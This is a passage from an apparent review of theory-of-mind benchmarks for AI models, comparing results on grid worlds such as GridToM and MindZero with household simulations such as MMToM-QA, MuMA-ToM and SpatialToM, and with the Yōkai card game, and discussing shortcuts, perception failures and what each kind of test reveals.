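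The ranking of the general models did not carry over. Gemini 3 Pro scored 33 points higher than the thinking version of GPT-5.2 in the grid but 13 points lower in the household. This may be because the models received the grid as an image and the household scenes as text. Poor vision is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ThoughtTracing and AutoToM each scored only 57.3% with GPT-5.2 even though they received the grid as text with exact coordinates.

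### How inverse planning left the grid

Inverse planning has also moved from simple scenes to richer ones, over a longer period. Jin and colleagues extended it to household scenes by using a small language model to estimate how likely each action would be under a given belief and goal. Their program, BIP-ALM, scored 76.7% on MMToM-QA, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4V and 93.0% for people.

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) then tested BIP-ALM on episodes with two people, and its score fell to 33.9% on questions with three options, about the level of guessing. BIP-ALM had no way to represent one person's beliefs about another's goal. Shi and colleagues built a new version, LIMP, which represents these beliefs and describes everything in ordinary language instead of hand-designed symbols. LIMP scored 76.6%, or 55.3% without inverse planning. Inverse planning still worked after both moves,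 but each time researchers had to rebuild much of the program around it.

### What richer benchmarks add and what they cost

MMToM-QA has 134 videos, each showing 36 actions on average. The scenes are much more varied than GridToM's, but also harder to interpret. People answered 93.0% of the questions correctly with video and text, 82.5% with text alone and 68.9% with video alone. The text lists what is inside closed containers, which the video often can't show.

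The richer scenes don't rule out shortcuts. In two types of belief question, a woman who wants a cupcake is about to open a cabinet, which contains a cupcake in the first type but not in the second. In both, the right answer is that she thinks there is a cupcake inside, since otherwise she would not be opening it. GPT-4V got 94% of the first type right and 13% of the second, apparently because it answered from the cabinet's real contents. In the third type, the person walks past a container without checking it, and the right answer is that they don't expect to find the object there. A program could therefore answer all 300 belief questions by checking whether the person approaches the container or passes it. Like GridToM's door rule, this check is arguably a minimal form of the intended reasoning.

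MuMA-ToM adds social goals, with 225 episodes in which two people may help each other, hinder each other or act independently. For example, if Sarah moves David's book, she may be hindering him, or she may be trying to help but be wrong about where he wants it. Because the same actions can fit both explanations, every question has to state or imply some of a person's mental states before asking about a different one. A grid version would need the same assumptions about mental states.

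People scored 93.5% on MuMA-ToM, and the best general model of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 56.4%. Giving GPT-4o a correct list of the actions raised its score only from 50.6% to 53.2%, so misreading the video was not its main problem. The models had particular difficulty recognising when one person was deliberately hindering another.

*SoMi-ToM* gives up more control by letting language models play freely. In each of 35 tasks in the video game Minecraft, three agents talk, gather materials and make something together, and in 15 of the tasks one of them secretly obstructs the others. Experts wrote the correct answers to 1,225 questions. On average, the models scored 40.1 points lower than people from an agent's own viewpoint and 26.4 points lower from an outside viewpoint.

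The first-person questions are about what materials an agent has, so answering them takes a lot of bookkeeping. For example, one log makes four planks, and a boat uses five. One of the models' main errors was losing track of used materials, which a model can do without misunderstanding other minds. The benchmark also treats an agent as still "having" a crafting table after putting it down, a convention as artificial as GridToM's all-revealing doorway.

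In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ask models to act instead of choosing between answers. In 390 of their 590 household scenes, someone has a false belief, such as where an apple is, and the model has to recognize this and write a plan to help. In the other 200, the model has to infer an unstated goal. Each scene took 25 to 70 minutes to produce, whereas GridToM's scripts could generate hundreds automatically.

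Open-ended answers are also hard to score. The benchmark compares each plan with one reference plan, and people scored 19.4 and 26.3 out of 100 on the two action measures. GPT-4o scored much lower, at 1.8 and 2.9, but the low human scores suggest that the benchmark marked many sensible plans wrong. When GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning was consistent and helpful, it rated Gemini 2.5 Flash above the people.

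### Keeping grid-like control in a household

A richer world can be controlled as closely as a simple one. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same household simulator as MMToM-QA but calculates the correct answers from the positions of the walls, objects and cameras. Its 1,172 questions cover 14 types of task, from working out what another agent can see to predicting where it will go next.

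When the researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra a written record of the physical events instead of the videos, its accuracy on 280 questions rose from 61.1% to 87.1%. Much of its difficulty was therefore in working out what had happened, although the record also contained facts that the videos did not show.

Even with the written record, Astra still made errors. In one type of question, an agent sees that something has moved but can't tell which of several identical objects it was, so the right answer is sometimes that the agent is unsure. Astra recognised this in only 5 of 14 cases. On questions about which of two objects an agent meant, it made the opposite mistake and answered "unsure" all 20 times, although 10 of the questions had a definite answer. Because Astra did not have to interpret a video, these failures suggest a problem with its reasoning rather than its perception, as failures in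 a grid world are meant to. A grid with two identical balls could test the same kind of uncertainty.

In both simple and rich scenes, models have failed to act on what they correctly inferred about another agent. In the director experiment, which used coloured blocks and a partition, the models could identify what the other person saw but often ignored it when choosing a block. Yin and colleagues found something similar in a pair of household videos where two agents had to go to different cabinets. When asked, the model correctly predicted where its partner would go in each video. But it planned to go to the same cabinet itself in both videos, and in one of them that was the partner's cabinet. This is a single constructed case, and the director experiment tested different models, so it is only a hint that the error is general.

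### A simple game with long-lasting beliefs

A visually simple scene can also demand much more belief tracking than GridToM does. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling (2025) turned a cooperative card game into a test of belief tracking. In the two-player version, nine cards of three colours lie face down on a grid. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint. The players win if all the cards of each colour end up connected.

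Players can stop early for a higher score, but they lose if the cards aren't yet in order. Players who stop early usually have to rely on what a partner's moves imply about cards they haven't seen themselves. For instance, if a partner moves a blue card next to another card, the second card is probably blue too.

| Player | Games won | Games won by stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| People (5 people, 25 games) | 95.0% | 65.0% |
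| Best agent with perfect memory | 71.8% | 0.0% |
| Best agent without perfect memory | 48.3% | 0.0% |

The agents with perfect memory received every card they had seen as part of their input, so neither poor vision nor forgetting explains why they never stopped early. But the failure may not be specific to theory of mind. The agents learned by trial and error with about a thousand or more possible actions, and an agent that loses whenever it stops early may give up on stopping early before it learns when that is safe.

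Ruhdorfer and colleagues therefore paired agents that had trained separately, and success rates fell by 88.5% on average. The agents had evidently learned conventions that only their training partners shared. Retraining them so that they could not rely on particular colours or directions made them better with unfamiliar partners but much worse overall.

The researchers then set up a position in which the best move depended on interpreting a partner's earlier move. They ranked all the possible actions by how likely the retrained agents were to take them. The best move ranked about 87th on average for the agent with perfect memory and 99th for the other, while moves that put the wrong colours together ranked around 30th. The agents' skill did not even carry over to a new partner in the same game, so their success with familiar partners is very weak evidence of how they would work with people.

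### How much a grid failure or success tells us

Failure in a grid world is arguably especially informative, because a bare scene leaves few other explanations. This argument is weak without controls that test those explanations. The director experiment supports it, since a control showed that the models could see the blocks and follow the instruction, and the Yōkai experiments support it in part. But GPT-4o's failure on GridToM's videos may have been largely perceptual, and some people failed the true-belief controls because of the rule about open doors.

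The results in *MindZero* also count against this argument. GPT-5.2 did no better than chance in the grid, even with thinking turned on, but the thinking version scored 73.5% in the household, where half the questions are about goals. At least part of its failure in the grid must therefore have come from something other than an inability to infer goals, such as trouble reading the picture or reasoning about distances.

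The opposing argument is that success in a grid is weak evidence that a model can understand people in ordinary scenes. Gemini 3 Pro's drop from 83.7% in the grid to 60.8% in the household fits this view, as does the fact that grids leave out things such as tone of voice and background knowledge. But the household benchmarks have similar limits. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies reliance on household settings and synthetic videos as the main weakness of multimodal tests. The people in these videos are programs whose beliefs come from rules, much like GridToM's triangles. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* adds that the benchmarks rarely test a model while it is interacting with someone.

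A few studies have used real people. Jin and colleagues had three participants control the character in 40 videos set in two new apartments, and report that BIP-ALM still worked on them. In the MindZero study, 12 students did household tasks in a simulated apartment with a helper. They finished 19.7% faster when MindZero guided the helper and 23.4% faster when Gemini 3 Flash did, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. In both studies, people made the decisions in simulated apartments. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* describes ToMCAT, which uses footage of real children solving puzzles with a robot's help. Shi and colleagues planned a test set of real videos and listed moving from simulation to reality as future work.

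No published study seems to have tested the same models on grid and household versions of the same false-belief story. Comparing scores on GridToM and MMToM-QA can't replace such a study, because the two datasets require different inferences. In GridToM, the model is shown what an agent saw and must infer what the agent believes, while in MMToM-QA it is shown what a person does and must infer which belief would explain it. This difference alone may greatly affect scores. In SpatialToM, which has both kinds of question in the same simulated homes, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9% on inferring an agent's knowledge from what the agent had seen and 96.3% on inferring a belief from the agent's search.
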